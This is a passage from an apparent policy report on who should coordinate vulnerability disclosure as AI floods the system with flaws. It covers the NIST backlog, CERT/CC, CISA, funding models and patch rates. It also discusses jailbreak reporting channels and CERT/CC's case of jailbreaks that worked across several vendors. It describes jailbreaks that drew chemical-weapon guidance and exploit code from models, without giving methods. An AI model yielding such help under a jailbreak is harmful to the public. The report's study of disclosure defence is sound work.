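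NIST's priorities are sensible for a federal agency, but they favour the government's own software. A flaw in a program that only dentists use would probably not qualify for priority until someone exploited it. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has provided one. That organisation is often the supplier, which may prefer a lower score. Others can still dispute the score, but the change removes one independent check.

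Just Security's *NIST Can’t Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* blames underinvestment in what it calls a public good. More money would help, but hiring at a normal pace probably wouldn't have been enough, since NIST's output grew by 45% in a year and still fell short. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded for the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, arguing that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management. They proposed structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system, which includes the database.

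The backlog is a reason to be cautious about a federal coordinator, because it built up in a program that both parties supported and nobody had tried to abolish. But a foundation with the same workload would have had the same problem. Its main advantage would have been that it could charge the companies that build products on the data.

### Too few analysts for Gold Eagle

CERT/CC may face the same shortage. In August Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC's budget didn't cover enough analysts for the volume of reports Gold Eagle was expected to send through VINCE. Unless the budget grew, reports could wait weeks or even months for an analyst.

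The Software Engineering Institute planned to have AI rank the reports first, but nobody announced money for more analysts.

Since CISA moved to its own platform in September, its analysts have handled the agency's cases. The move left CERT/CC with fewer cases but added no analysts, and it shifted work to an agency that was itself short of staff.

Moussouris's advice was "Don't boil the ocean". She said that the country's critical software contains far more flaws than any single organisation can handle, so the government should decide deliberately how much capacity to build. This applies to Akrites and Athena as well. It also raises the questions of how large a team would have to be and how much of the work AI can take over.

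### How quickly a backlog grows

Suppose a coordinator receives 200 reports a week. That is about 10,000 a year, nearly four times what CISA expected from its own form in 2024 and well below what Athena took in. Make the following assumptions, which are illustrative and don't describe any particular coordinator:

- 40% of the reports are duplicates, which leaves 120 separate cases a week.
- An analyst needs one hour to read a report and check whether it is a duplicate.
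- Each separate case then takes ten hours, five to validate the flaw and five to deal with suppliers and publish.
- The coordinator has 20 analysts, each with 30 hours a week for casework, or 600 hours in total.

The average report needs 1 + (0.6 × 10) = 7 hours. The team can therefore finish 600 ÷ 7, or about 86 reports a week, and

backlog = weeks × (reports arriving per week − reports finished per week).

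After 13 weeks, about 1,490 reports are waiting. A finder who submits a report then will wait about 17 weeks for the team to clear the earlier ones.

Now suppose AI sorts the reports, so an analyst spends six minutes on each. It also reproduces the flaws, which cuts validation from five hours to one. Dealing with suppliers still takes five hours, so the average report needs 0.1 + (0.6 × 6) = 3.7 hours. The table compares the two cases and adds two variations.

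| | No automation | Automated triage | Automated triage, seven fewer analysts | Automated triage, 400 reports a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst hours per report | 7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Reports finished per week | 86 | 162 | 105 | 162 |
| Backlog after 13 weeks | 1,490 | 490 | 1,230 | 3,090 |
| Wait for a new report | 17 weeks | 3 weeks | 12 weeks | 19 weeks |

Automation cuts the backlog by two thirds but doesn't stop it growing, because 120 cases at five hours each use all 600 hours even if sorting and validation take no time. To do better, the coordinator would have to spend less time on suppliers, for example by sending routine bugs straight to the maintainers and keeping its analysts for cases with many parties. CERT/CC already does something like this when it declines cases that a finder and a supplier can handle themselves.

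The third column applies a staff cut about as large as CISA's. Losing seven of 20 analysts cancels roughly three quarters of the gain from automation. In the fourth, finders also use AI and the number of reports doubles. Even with automation, the backlog is then larger than the team would have had with the original number of reports and no automation.

Real coordinators would deal with the most dangerous flaws first instead of taking reports strictly in order, so the long waits would fall mostly on minor flaws. But a person or a model has to recognise that a flaw is dangerous before it can go to the front. A 17-week wait is also much longer than the 45 days after which CISA may publish. Those 45 days start only when the agency first tries to contact the supplier, so a report that nobody has opened has no deadline.

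Keeping up would take 47 analysts without automation and 25 with it. If each analyst costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, the larger team would cost $9.4 million a year and the smaller one $5 million, only $1 million more than the existing 20 analysts. The larger figure is close to the $8 million a year that the 2024 memo proposed for a federal office on dangerous AI capabilities. These are small sums for the federal government or a large AI company. Securing the money every year is harder, as is keeping experienced analysts, who can earn more at the companies whose flaws they help disclose.

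### Whether outside money is steadier

Supporters of a nonprofit coordinator say that having many funders would prevent a repeat of April 2025. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. A coordinator with one funder then has a 10% chance of losing all its income that year. A coordinator with ten equal funders who decide independently loses a tenth of its income in an average year, but the chance that four or more leave in the same year is only about 1.3%, and the chance that all ten leave is negligible.

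A coordinator's funders may not withdraw independently of one another. Akrites and the Frontier Model Forum draw on many of the same technology companies, and a fall in AI investment could hit most of them at once. These companies might also all lose interest if AI models became good enough to fix most bugs without a coordinator. A government department, some banks and a few software companies would be safer funders than ten AI companies, because they would be less likely to run into financial trouble at the same time.

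Outside money also tends to be easier to promise than to collect. In mid-2025, Energy Central's *No funding issue and other fairy stories* reported Allor as saying that large companies and governments were ready to fund the CVE Foundation when the time came. A later post on the same site, *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying*, expressed the belief that these commitments could support a much bigger contract for MITRE than CISA's. The time never came, so no funder had to pay. After CISA renewed the contract, the Foundation began to rethink its plans, and Allor asked, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?"

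His position is understandable, but a backup funder is useful only if it is ready when the main one fails, and people lose interest in a backup when the main funder seems reliable. The Foundation had the most support in the weeks when CISA looked least dependable. If CISA falters again in 2028, the organisers may have to collect promises all over again.

Each kind of private funding also has its own drawbacks. Membership fees come in every year, but members expect something in return, and the most obvious thing a coordinator can sell them is early notice of flaws. The Center for Internet Security's switch to fees meant charging for warnings to towns that may have no security budget. Grants don't have to benefit the donor, but they run out. The $12.5 million that AI and technology companies gave for open-source security in March 2026 would fund the 25-analyst team for two and a half years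 if it all went to analysts, but the money has many other uses.

There is a good argument for asking AI companies to pay more, because their models produce much of the extra work and they earn money from selling them. A fee for each report would be a mistake because it would discourage finders from reporting. An annual contribution based on company size would avoid this, and the coordinator could publish the amounts so that outsiders could watch for favouritism.

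AI companies could also contribute labour. At VulnCon, Cerkovnik said that they should be better represented in the CVE program, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that they might become numbering authorities, which can assign CVE identifiers themselves. The program had 502 of these authorities by the end of March 2026, so much of its work already takes place outside MITRE. In the example above, a company that removed duplicates and validated every flaw before sending it would save the coordinator most of the hours that don't involve suppliers. It would also know its models' typical mistakes better than the coordinator. But the coordinator would still need to check a sample, because a company may become careless when it checks its own work.

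An outside operator with several funders, including the government, has the best prospects for continuity. Federal money can pay for cases that no member would support, and private money can keep analysts at work during a government shutdown or a contract dispute. Neither CERT/CC nor Akrites has this mix of funding now.

A coordinator could also protect open cases by keeping a reserve. If a difficult case lasts six months, the 25-analyst team would need about $2.5 million in reserve to finish its open cases after losing all its income. A nonprofit can save that much over several years. A federal agency generally can't set aside unspent money, so if CISA hosts the cases, the closest substitute would be a standing agreement for CERT/CC to take them over, with the money committed in advance.

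## Flaws in AI models that are not ordinary security bugs

CISA built VINCE-NT for vulnerabilities that may receive a CVE identifier, and many AI flaws never will. More money and analysts won't help a finder whose report falls outside the coordinator's scope. The CVE Program has focused on a different problem. More than 700 people registered for its July 2026 forum on AI, which, according to the program's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), covered bugs that AI models find in software, not flaws in the models.

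### What qualifies for a CVE identifier

The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on August 25, 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also mention conditions that let someone violate a security policy. Numbering authorities may not reject a flaw solely because it involves AI. If they can't decide after a good-faith effort, they should assign an identifier.

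That leaves some room for AI flaws, but another rule could exclude jailbreaks. Under that rule, getting past a detection method that is "inherently imperfect" should not normally count as a vulnerability. The rules don't mention jailbreaks, but a developer could easily argue that a model's filters are such a method. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

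The developer also often decides first whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI assigns CVE identifiers for its own products, and its assignment policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally assigns no identifier to faults on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs. If a flaw is already public and the developer declines to assign an identifier or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the CVE Program must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If the flaw is still secret and the developer denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. A quick independent decision is therefore available only for published flaws, but a finder should not publish a dangerous jailbreak.

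| Flaw | Does CVE cover it now? | Who accepts a report |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker makes an AI product leak data or act without permission | Often, in software that customers install; less often in online services | Suppliers' security teams, CERT/CC, CISA |
| Theft of a model, or of enough information to copy it | Sometimes | Suppliers' security teams, CERT/CC, CISA |
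| Jailbreak that works on many models | Rarely | CERT/CC; a few developers, for some subjects |
| Dangerous biological, chemical or cyber help | Not for the dangerous answer itself | OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly through restricted bounty programs |
| Leak of personal data | Usually, if a software fault exposes it; disputed if the model memorised it in training | Suppliers' security and privacy teams |
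| Biased or harmful advice | No | Feedback buttons, public incident databases, occasional bias bounties |

A prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, fits easily into a conventional vulnerability record. An attacker could use planted text to extract the contents of a private discussion. The flaw's record in GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists the affected versions, so customers can check whether to update, whereas ChatGPT users have no version to check. Zafran, a security company, noted that seven issues in ChatGPT that might leak personal data were of a kind that typically gets no vulnerability identifier, because they concern the system's behaviour rather than a single defect that a supplier can patch.

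The CVE list has an entry for a flaw that allowed model theft. The email security company Proofpoint attached scores to messages, and attackers could collect enough of those scores to train a copy of its filter and look for emails that would get through. When researchers found a way to get malware past an AI detector made by Cylance, CERT/CC published a note, but the flaw received no CVE identifier. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites both cases as evidence that the existing system lacks precedents for judging flaws in models.

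NVIDIA argues that vulnerability identifiers usually shouldn't be assigned to individual models, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around them. This describes the GitLab case well, but it doesn't account for a jailbreak that works on the bare model, or for a chatbot that gives bad mental-health advice, which Longpre and Appel count among the harms that AI flaws already cause.

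### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

Few flaws without a CVE identifier have a good reporting channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programs for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's own grading. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

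These agreements cause a particular problem when several developers' models share a flaw. A researcher who submits a jailbreak for such a flaw to one company may not be free to tell the others, so the agreement can keep the method from developers who need to block it as well as from criminals.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programs. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, such as a thumbs-down button, which don't let researchers describe a method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. A company might also avoid answering because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue it later, though this is only a suspicion.

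Anthropic opened a much better channel in mid-2026, but only for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyber tasks. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why cyber got an open channel when biological weapons didn't. The timing supports this, since Anthropic announced the program as it was bringing Fable 5 back online.

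### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues point out that models, unlike ordinary software, are expected to make some errors. A spam filter is expected to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, but a report of an easy way to get any email through is valuable. To tell a flaw from an ordinary error, a coordinator needs to know what the developer intended the model to do and how often it should succeed.

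Their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, therefore defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. It has four parts:

- **Extended model cards.** A model card is a document describing a model. The developer would add a statement of purpose, measurable targets such as a maximum error rate, and a list of known problems that it can't or won't fix within a year.
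- **Changing scope.** If enough people use a model for something the card doesn't mention, that use comes into scope. A chatbot that millions of people consult about their health would have to answer for its medical advice even if the developer had never advertised it for that.
- **An adjudication panel.** Independent experts hear appeals when the developer rejects a report.
- **Automated verification.** The finder submits prompts and outputs in a form that a program can rerun. The system repeats the test on later versions, since a fixed flaw can come back.

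The panel matters most when the evidence is statistical. Suppose a developer promises in an image generator's card that women will appear in half of its pictures of doctors, and a finder submits 100 pictures of which only 35 show women. If the card were accurate, a sample with 35 or fewer women would turn up about once in 570 tries, so the report looks convincing. But if the finder made 20 batches and submitted only the worst, the chance of getting at least one such batch rises to about 3.5%, and the developer can reject the report as a biased sample. The panel can then ask for the developer's own test results, review them in confidence and decide who is right, whereas an ordinary coordinator can only mediate the dispute.

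The proposal's weak point is its reliance on the card, because a developer that promises little there can be held to little. Cattell and colleagues accept that a company could release a model with no protections and declare prompt injection out of scope. The rule about common uses limits this, but at first each company would identify the common uses of its own models. The proposal also gives the panel no power over a developer that ignores it.

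The trial took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where nearly 500 people tested OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Each report had to give statistical evidence of a pattern rather than a single shocking answer. Representatives of the model's safety program judged the reports and paid bounties for those that showed a need to change the model's documentation. The event showed that outsiders can produce this kind of report and that a willing developer can act on it. OLMo is an open model whose developer had agreed to take part, so the trial is weak evidence of how well a panel would work with a company that wanted to suppress a report. It also involved only one model, so nobody had to coordinate a fix among competitors.

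### CERT/CC's AI cases

CERT/CC has coordinated among competitors, with mixed results. In 2023 its parent institute decided that AI needed its own response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team now reviews AI reports alongside CERT/CC's analysts. In January 2025 CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, a note on a jailbreak of a single product.

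A harder case followed within weeks, when two researchers had each found a jailbreak that worked, almost word for word, on chatbots from most of the leading developers. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the coordinators notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18, and X, whose chatbot is Grok, on April 8. They published on April 25, which gave the first five companies 50 days and X only 17.

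CERT/CC reported that various suppliers had sent statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks. But its list of suppliers includes a statement only from DeepSeek. The other six are marked "unknown", with a note that CERT/CC had received no statement. Microsoft isn't on the list, although CERT/CC named its Copilot among the affected products. Customers comparing chatbots therefore can't tell from this which suppliers fixed which jailbreaks.

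In its reply, DeepSeek accepted that the behaviour was a jailbreak but denied that it was an "architectural-level vulnerability", and its entry for the first jailbreak is marked "not affected". A supplier in a software case can say that its product doesn't contain the faulty code, whereas DeepSeek was disputing what counts as a fault. An adjudication panel could have settled that question, but CERT/CC could only publish DeepSeek's reply.

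The note gives no CVE identifier, although Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI response team, told Carnegie Mellon University that CERT/CC can issue them for AI flaws. CERT/CC took the case without one, which is an important advantage over a host whose platform starts from the CVE list. But CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, so the case doesn't show how it would handle a jailbreak that could help someone kill people.

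### Flaws that need classified knowledge

Someone has to judge how much a dangerous answer from an AI model would help an attacker, and the best argument for a government host is that it may be better able to do this. A chemist can check a recipe against published work but may not know which step has defeated terrorists in the past. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories may know but can't tell an ordinary nonprofit. Testing a recipe is also dangerous, and often illegal for a private body.

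The obvious candidate to coordinate disclosure of these flaws is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other developers' models, judge its severity, share the results within government and authorise publication. The response could then range from a patch to cutting off public access.

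The proposal was a reaction to the Fable 5 shutdown. Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive discussed the problem with the White House by phone. An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that on June 12 the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down two models, without details of the threat. But officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic, and a senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had not taken the request for fixes seriously enough.

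The testing came after the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic wanted its product back, but Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also described the technique as very simple. If Anthropic's comparison is right, a few days of testing before the order might have avoided an 18-day shutdown. The government had a body able to do that testing, which supports CNAS's case for a fixed process and is a warning about what officials may do without one.

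Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. A grader scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack needs and how easily someone could obtain the technique. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do is level 0 regardless of its other scores. The Amazon finding would probably have been rated at or near level 0.

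Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and suggests giving it to a neutral industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards. That is sensible, but the neutral body would still need someone with a security clearance to assign the first score to jailbreaks involving weapons.

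CAISI may not be able to do all this. The June executive order on AI didn't give it the central role in testing models. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. An organization can test models in secret, but a coordinator needs to be able to publish because that is its main way to pressure a supplier. CNAS's plan would also involve the NSA in receiving reports, which would deter some of the finders the plan needs.

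An outside coordinator could still draw on classified knowledge. It could keep the case, send CAISI the model's output, and ask how much that output would help an attacker. CAISI wouldn't need the finder's name to answer.

### An agency that judges what a model may say

Classified knowledge doesn't help a government host judge biased or harmful advice, and the host is at a serious disadvantage in these cases. Whoever calls an answer flawed has to decide what the model should have said. If a chatbot gives one-sided answers about abortion or tells a parent to delay a vaccine, the host's ruling will anger one side or the other.

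The US government already takes positions on political bias in AI models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. That September CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives more often than American models did. The finding may well be correct and useful, but a future president could ask for the same kind of test for opinions that Americans hold.

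The First Amendment limits what officials can demand. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can't use threats of regulatory action to make private companies suppress speech for them. Courts haven't settled how far this protects a chatbot's answers. A developer that saw the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 in an afternoon may feel obliged to comply with a letter from a federal coordinator, even if the coordinator only passes on reports. Senator Rand Paul's objection to renewing the 2015 information-sharing act shows that this kind of suspicion can also reduce political support for a coordinator's unrelated work.

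A private panel would face the same disputes. Cattell and colleagues describe a moderation system that applies one rule to everyone and therefore removes more posts from whichever party breaks it more often. The system is neutral by one measure and biased by another, and the panel has to choose which measure to use. It can choose badly, but a developer can reject a private panel's ruling and argue in public without fearing an export control. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also calls for an independent third party to monitor reports, though for AI security incidents, where politics matters less.

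Limiting the government's role to flaws that create physical danger would remove most of the problem. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as vaccine advice, which is both a safety question and a political one. But help with nerve agents would clearly fall within that role, and political bias would clearly fall outside it.

### One jailbreak, six models

Suppose an independent researcher finds a jailbreak that gets detailed help with a chemical weapon from five companies' chatbots. It also works on a sixth developer's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The five companies can change the filters on their own servers, but the sixth developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

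If the researcher reports to a federal host, CISA receives the report first, through VINCE-NT. The report may stall immediately, because a jailbreak of this kind rarely qualifies for a CVE identifier and may fall outside CISA's legal authority. If an analyst recognizes the danger and forwards the report, and if CNAS's process exists by then, CAISI and the NSA reproduce the attack and brief other agencies. They are the best people to judge the chemistry. The developers probably find out only after officials have assessed the threat and perhaps discussed restricting the models. If the open-weight developer is Chinese, officials may not want to send it a working method. The public finds out last, when the agencies allow it.

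**An independent nonprofit** would tell the developers sooner. In the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, staff check the researcher's identity, outside specialists grade the output, and staff then notify all six developers and the relevant agencies at the same time. She can publish an account after an embargo and collect a bounty. The main obstacle is that nobody has built this clearinghouse, and the Frontier Model Forum's exchange isn't open to independent researchers. If someone did build it, the case could stall while the nonprofit looked for a chemist with the right clearance to grade the output, or if a developer didn't respond. If she had first tried one company's bounty program, her non-disclosure agreement might prevent her from reporting to the clearinghouse.

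**The funded outside operator** already exists as CERT/CC, which she can reach through its own form or FLARE-AI. Its analysts and the AI response team review the report, then notify the six developers, much as they did in March 2025. They would have to call in a government expert on the chemistry, so an agency would probably hear at about the same time. The case is most likely to stall at the end. CERT/CC usually publishes after 45 days if a supplier doesn't respond, but that threat is hard to carry out here because a published method would still work on every downloaded copy of the open-weight model.

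No host can fix those copies. A coordinator can warn the sites that distribute the model. It can also warn the companies that run the model for customers, and those companies can add their own filters. The coordinator can publish which models are affected and how serious the jailbreak is while permanently withholding the method. Withholding the method permanently departs from normal practice and makes the coordinator's claims harder for outsiders to check.

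CVE identifiers would add little even if the developers agreed to them. Products that don't share vulnerable code should get separate identifiers, so this jailbreak could have six, and someone would still have to explain that they all describe the same flaw.

Of the three routes, only CERT/CC's would let her report the flaw today with some confidence that all six developers would hear about it. For a flaw this dangerous, CERT/CC would need to agree with CAISI, before the report arrived, on how quickly CAISI must answer the question about chemistry and who else in the government may see the prompt.

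## Whether the host affects how quickly flaws are fixed

Users are safer only when someone fixes the flaw and they install the fix, whichever host the finder may prefer. Very little research compares hosts by that outcome. The closest evidence is an economic model from 2005 and a study of how suppliers behaved in the early 2000s, long before AI models were finding thousands of flaws.

### A coordinator that sells warnings

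In the early 2000s, companies such as iDefense began buying vulnerability reports and selling the information to subscribers. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities*, Kannan and Telang (2005) asked whether this market served users better than CERT/CC, which paid finders nothing and warned everyone for free.

In the model, a well-meaning finder and an attacker search for a single flaw. One intermediary, with no competitors, sets a reward for the finder and a subscription fee for users. The finder and the attacker then decide how hard to search, and users decide whether to subscribe. Most users would lose little in an attack, and a few would lose a lot. Anyone the intermediary warns in time is safe.

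Suppose the finder has a chance *a* of discovering the flaw during the software's lifetime, the attacker has a chance *b*, and each is equally likely to succeed at any moment. Then

chance that the finder is first = a × (1 − b/2)

chance that the finder is first and the attacker finds it later = a × b/2.

If *a* is 50% and *b* is 40%, these chances are 40% and 10%. An honest intermediary therefore saves a subscriber from an attack 10% of the time. But if it warns its subscribers and then leaks the flaw, attackers can exploit it against everyone else whenever the finder was first. A subscription then prevents an attack 40% of the time, so the intermediary can charge four times as much for it. At the most profitable fee, only the third of users with the most to lose subscribe.

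Kannan and Telang compare this leaking market with three alternatives: a market that forbids leaks, a CERT-type coordinator, and a "federally-funded social planner" that pays finders and warns everybody for free. The table shows users' expected loss, calculated from their equations and the values they used for their graphs. The loss includes any fees and is given as a percentage of what users would lose if an attack were certain. The planner's figures also include the cost of its rewards.

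| | Neither side finds the flaw without effort | Each side has a 30% chance without effort |
|---|---|---|
| Market with leaks | 57% | 73% |
| Market without leaks | 39% | 62% |
| CERT-type coordinator | 42% | 56% |
| Federally funded planner | 32% | 47% |

In the left-hand column, the attacker finds the flaw first 22% of the time under the leaking market, compared with 42% under the CERT-type coordinator, because the reward makes the finder search harder. Users still lose more under the market, since two thirds of them are exposed to the leak and the rest pay for protection. Banning leaks helps users a great deal, but they do better with a coordinator that warns everyone once finders report enough flaws without being paid.

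The planner performs best in the model because it combines rewards with free warnings. CISA, CERT/CC or a foundation with a federal grant could do the same. The model therefore supports public funding and not selling warnings, but it gives no reason to prefer a government host.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

The model includes no supplier and no patch. In it, users protect themselves as soon as they hear of the flaw, so more discovery and wider warnings always help. With AI-found vulnerabilities, a maintainer may take months to write a fix, and a warning issued before the fix is ready may help attackers more than users. The model also has only one flaw, so it leaves out delays caused by a backlog of reports.

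Rewards also matter less now, because AI companies search for flaws to test and promote their models and would do so without a payment from CERT/CC. Kannan and Telang conclude that the planner should stop paying once flaws are easy enough to find. The point at which it should stop depends on the damage an attack would do and the cost of searching. Under their formula, the planner stops when each side has a 3% chance of finding the flaw without effort for one set of values in the paper, but never stops for the values in the table.

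The assumption of a single intermediary also no longer holds, since a finder who suspects one hub of leaking can go to another. Kannan and Telang thought an intermediary could leak without legal liability, whereas hubs like Athena now promise to keep an embargo. But any hub that sells early notice still has an incentive to leak, because customers will pay more for the notice if publication endangers everyone else.

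### Patching in the early 2000s

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) studied how suppliers respond when a flaw becomes public, using cases from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They found that, at any given time, a supplier with an unpatched flaw was 137% more likely (about 2.4 times as likely) to release a patch if the flaw was public. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. In the version published in 2010, the effect was nearly two and a half times.

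Suppliers also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with suppliers and that its analysis helped them. This is the best direct evidence that a coordinator can speed up repairs, and it favours an established outside operator. However, CERT/CC chose its cases and may have picked flaws that suppliers would have hurried to fix anyway. The study accounts for severity ratings, but these don't capture everything that makes a supplier hurry. CISA did not exist at the time, so the study can't show whether a federal agency would have done as well.

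The effect of publication on repair speed is hard to see in raw data. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software research, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched and found that the curve did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up repair. This may be because suppliers learned of the most dangerous flaws privately and fixed them first. A comparison of hosts could mislead in the same way, because a host that takes the hardest cases will look slow.

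Later work has not filled the gap. In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) combined data from the National Vulnerability Database, the government's US-CERT team and suppliers' websites to explain how suppliers behave, not to rank coordinators.

### Thousands of reports, hundreds of patches

Anthropic publishes the most detailed recent figures. It uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, and by May 22, 2026, it had reported 1,596 of them to 281 projects. Maintainers had patched 97, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. Katie Moussouris still cited that count in July because Anthropic didn't update its dashboard until late August.

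The latest count, from Anthropic (2026), is for November 2:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Over those months, Anthropic's total grew by about 149 reports a week, while maintainers patched about 23 a week. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the reports they already have, even if Anthropic sent no more.

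Some of those reports don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and these may include false alarms. Other reports describe real bugs in code that attackers can rarely reach. Anthropic may also miss fixes that a project makes without announcing them.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its program for securing important software, gave another reason for the low count: most reports were still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period. That now explains less of the low count, because the 90 days for everything reported by May 22 ended by August 20. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 39% of them.

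In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. For each finding, Anthropic now publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the report that doesn't reveal its contents. When the disclosure period ends and Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the details match. The hash guards against rewriting a finding later, but it can't be used to check whether Anthropic missed a patch.

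### Whether the limit is maintainers

By November, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of Anthropic's reports, or 71%. Most reports were therefore reaching someone, which is a large part of a coordinator's job, but repairs still lagged far behind. By May, some maintainers had told Anthropic that they needed more time to design patches and had asked it to slow down, and a different host would have sent the reports to the same people.

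Organisations that can assign paid staff to their own code have fixed flaws much faster than open-source projects. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Anthropic reported that customers of its code-scanning product used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a disclosure process. The gap is so large that the difference in labour probably explains at least part of it, though the two groups' bugs may not have been equally hard to fix.

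Patch the Planet, a project that OpenAI and Trail of Bits announced in June, tries to supply that labour. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) accepts that "discovery alone does not protect users". Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers and paired them with maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the project found hundreds of bugs and produced 51 filed issues and 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) across 19 projects. A maintainer still has to review each change, but that usually takes less time than writing it.

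By August, maintainers had merged fixes for 23% of the potential bugs in Trail of Bits' public tally, while Anthropic's dashboard in November listed 12% of reports as patched. The two companies count differently, so the comparison only weakly suggests that engineers get better results when they submit a fix rather than just a report.

Any of the proposed hosts could pay for such engineers. Moussouris wants governments to fund open-source maintainers and to make companies spend a share of their profits from closed-source products on the open-source libraries they use. Governments could do both without holding any vulnerability reports.

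A host can still make a difference when the supplier has the staff to fix a flaw but doesn't treat it as urgent. A company that ignores a researcher may answer CERT/CC or CISA, and Arora and colleagues' results suggest that the prospect of publication will make it fix the flaw faster. Publication also puts pressure on volunteers, but it doesn't give them more time to work on a fix. The host should also matter more when many suppliers have to agree on a disclosure date than when a single maintainer has to fix a bug.

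The overall effect will be limited if most finders keep reporting to suppliers first, as Lorenc expects. If a coordinator handled a tenth of all flaws and halved their repair time, the average repair time for all flaws would fall by only 5%, assuming the coordinator's flaws would otherwise have taken as long to fix as the others.

Users also have to install the patch. Phoenix Security, a software vendor, cites a Verizon report finding that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. Federal advice on which patches are urgent could help, whoever coordinated the case.

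### Duplicate work outside the clearinghouse

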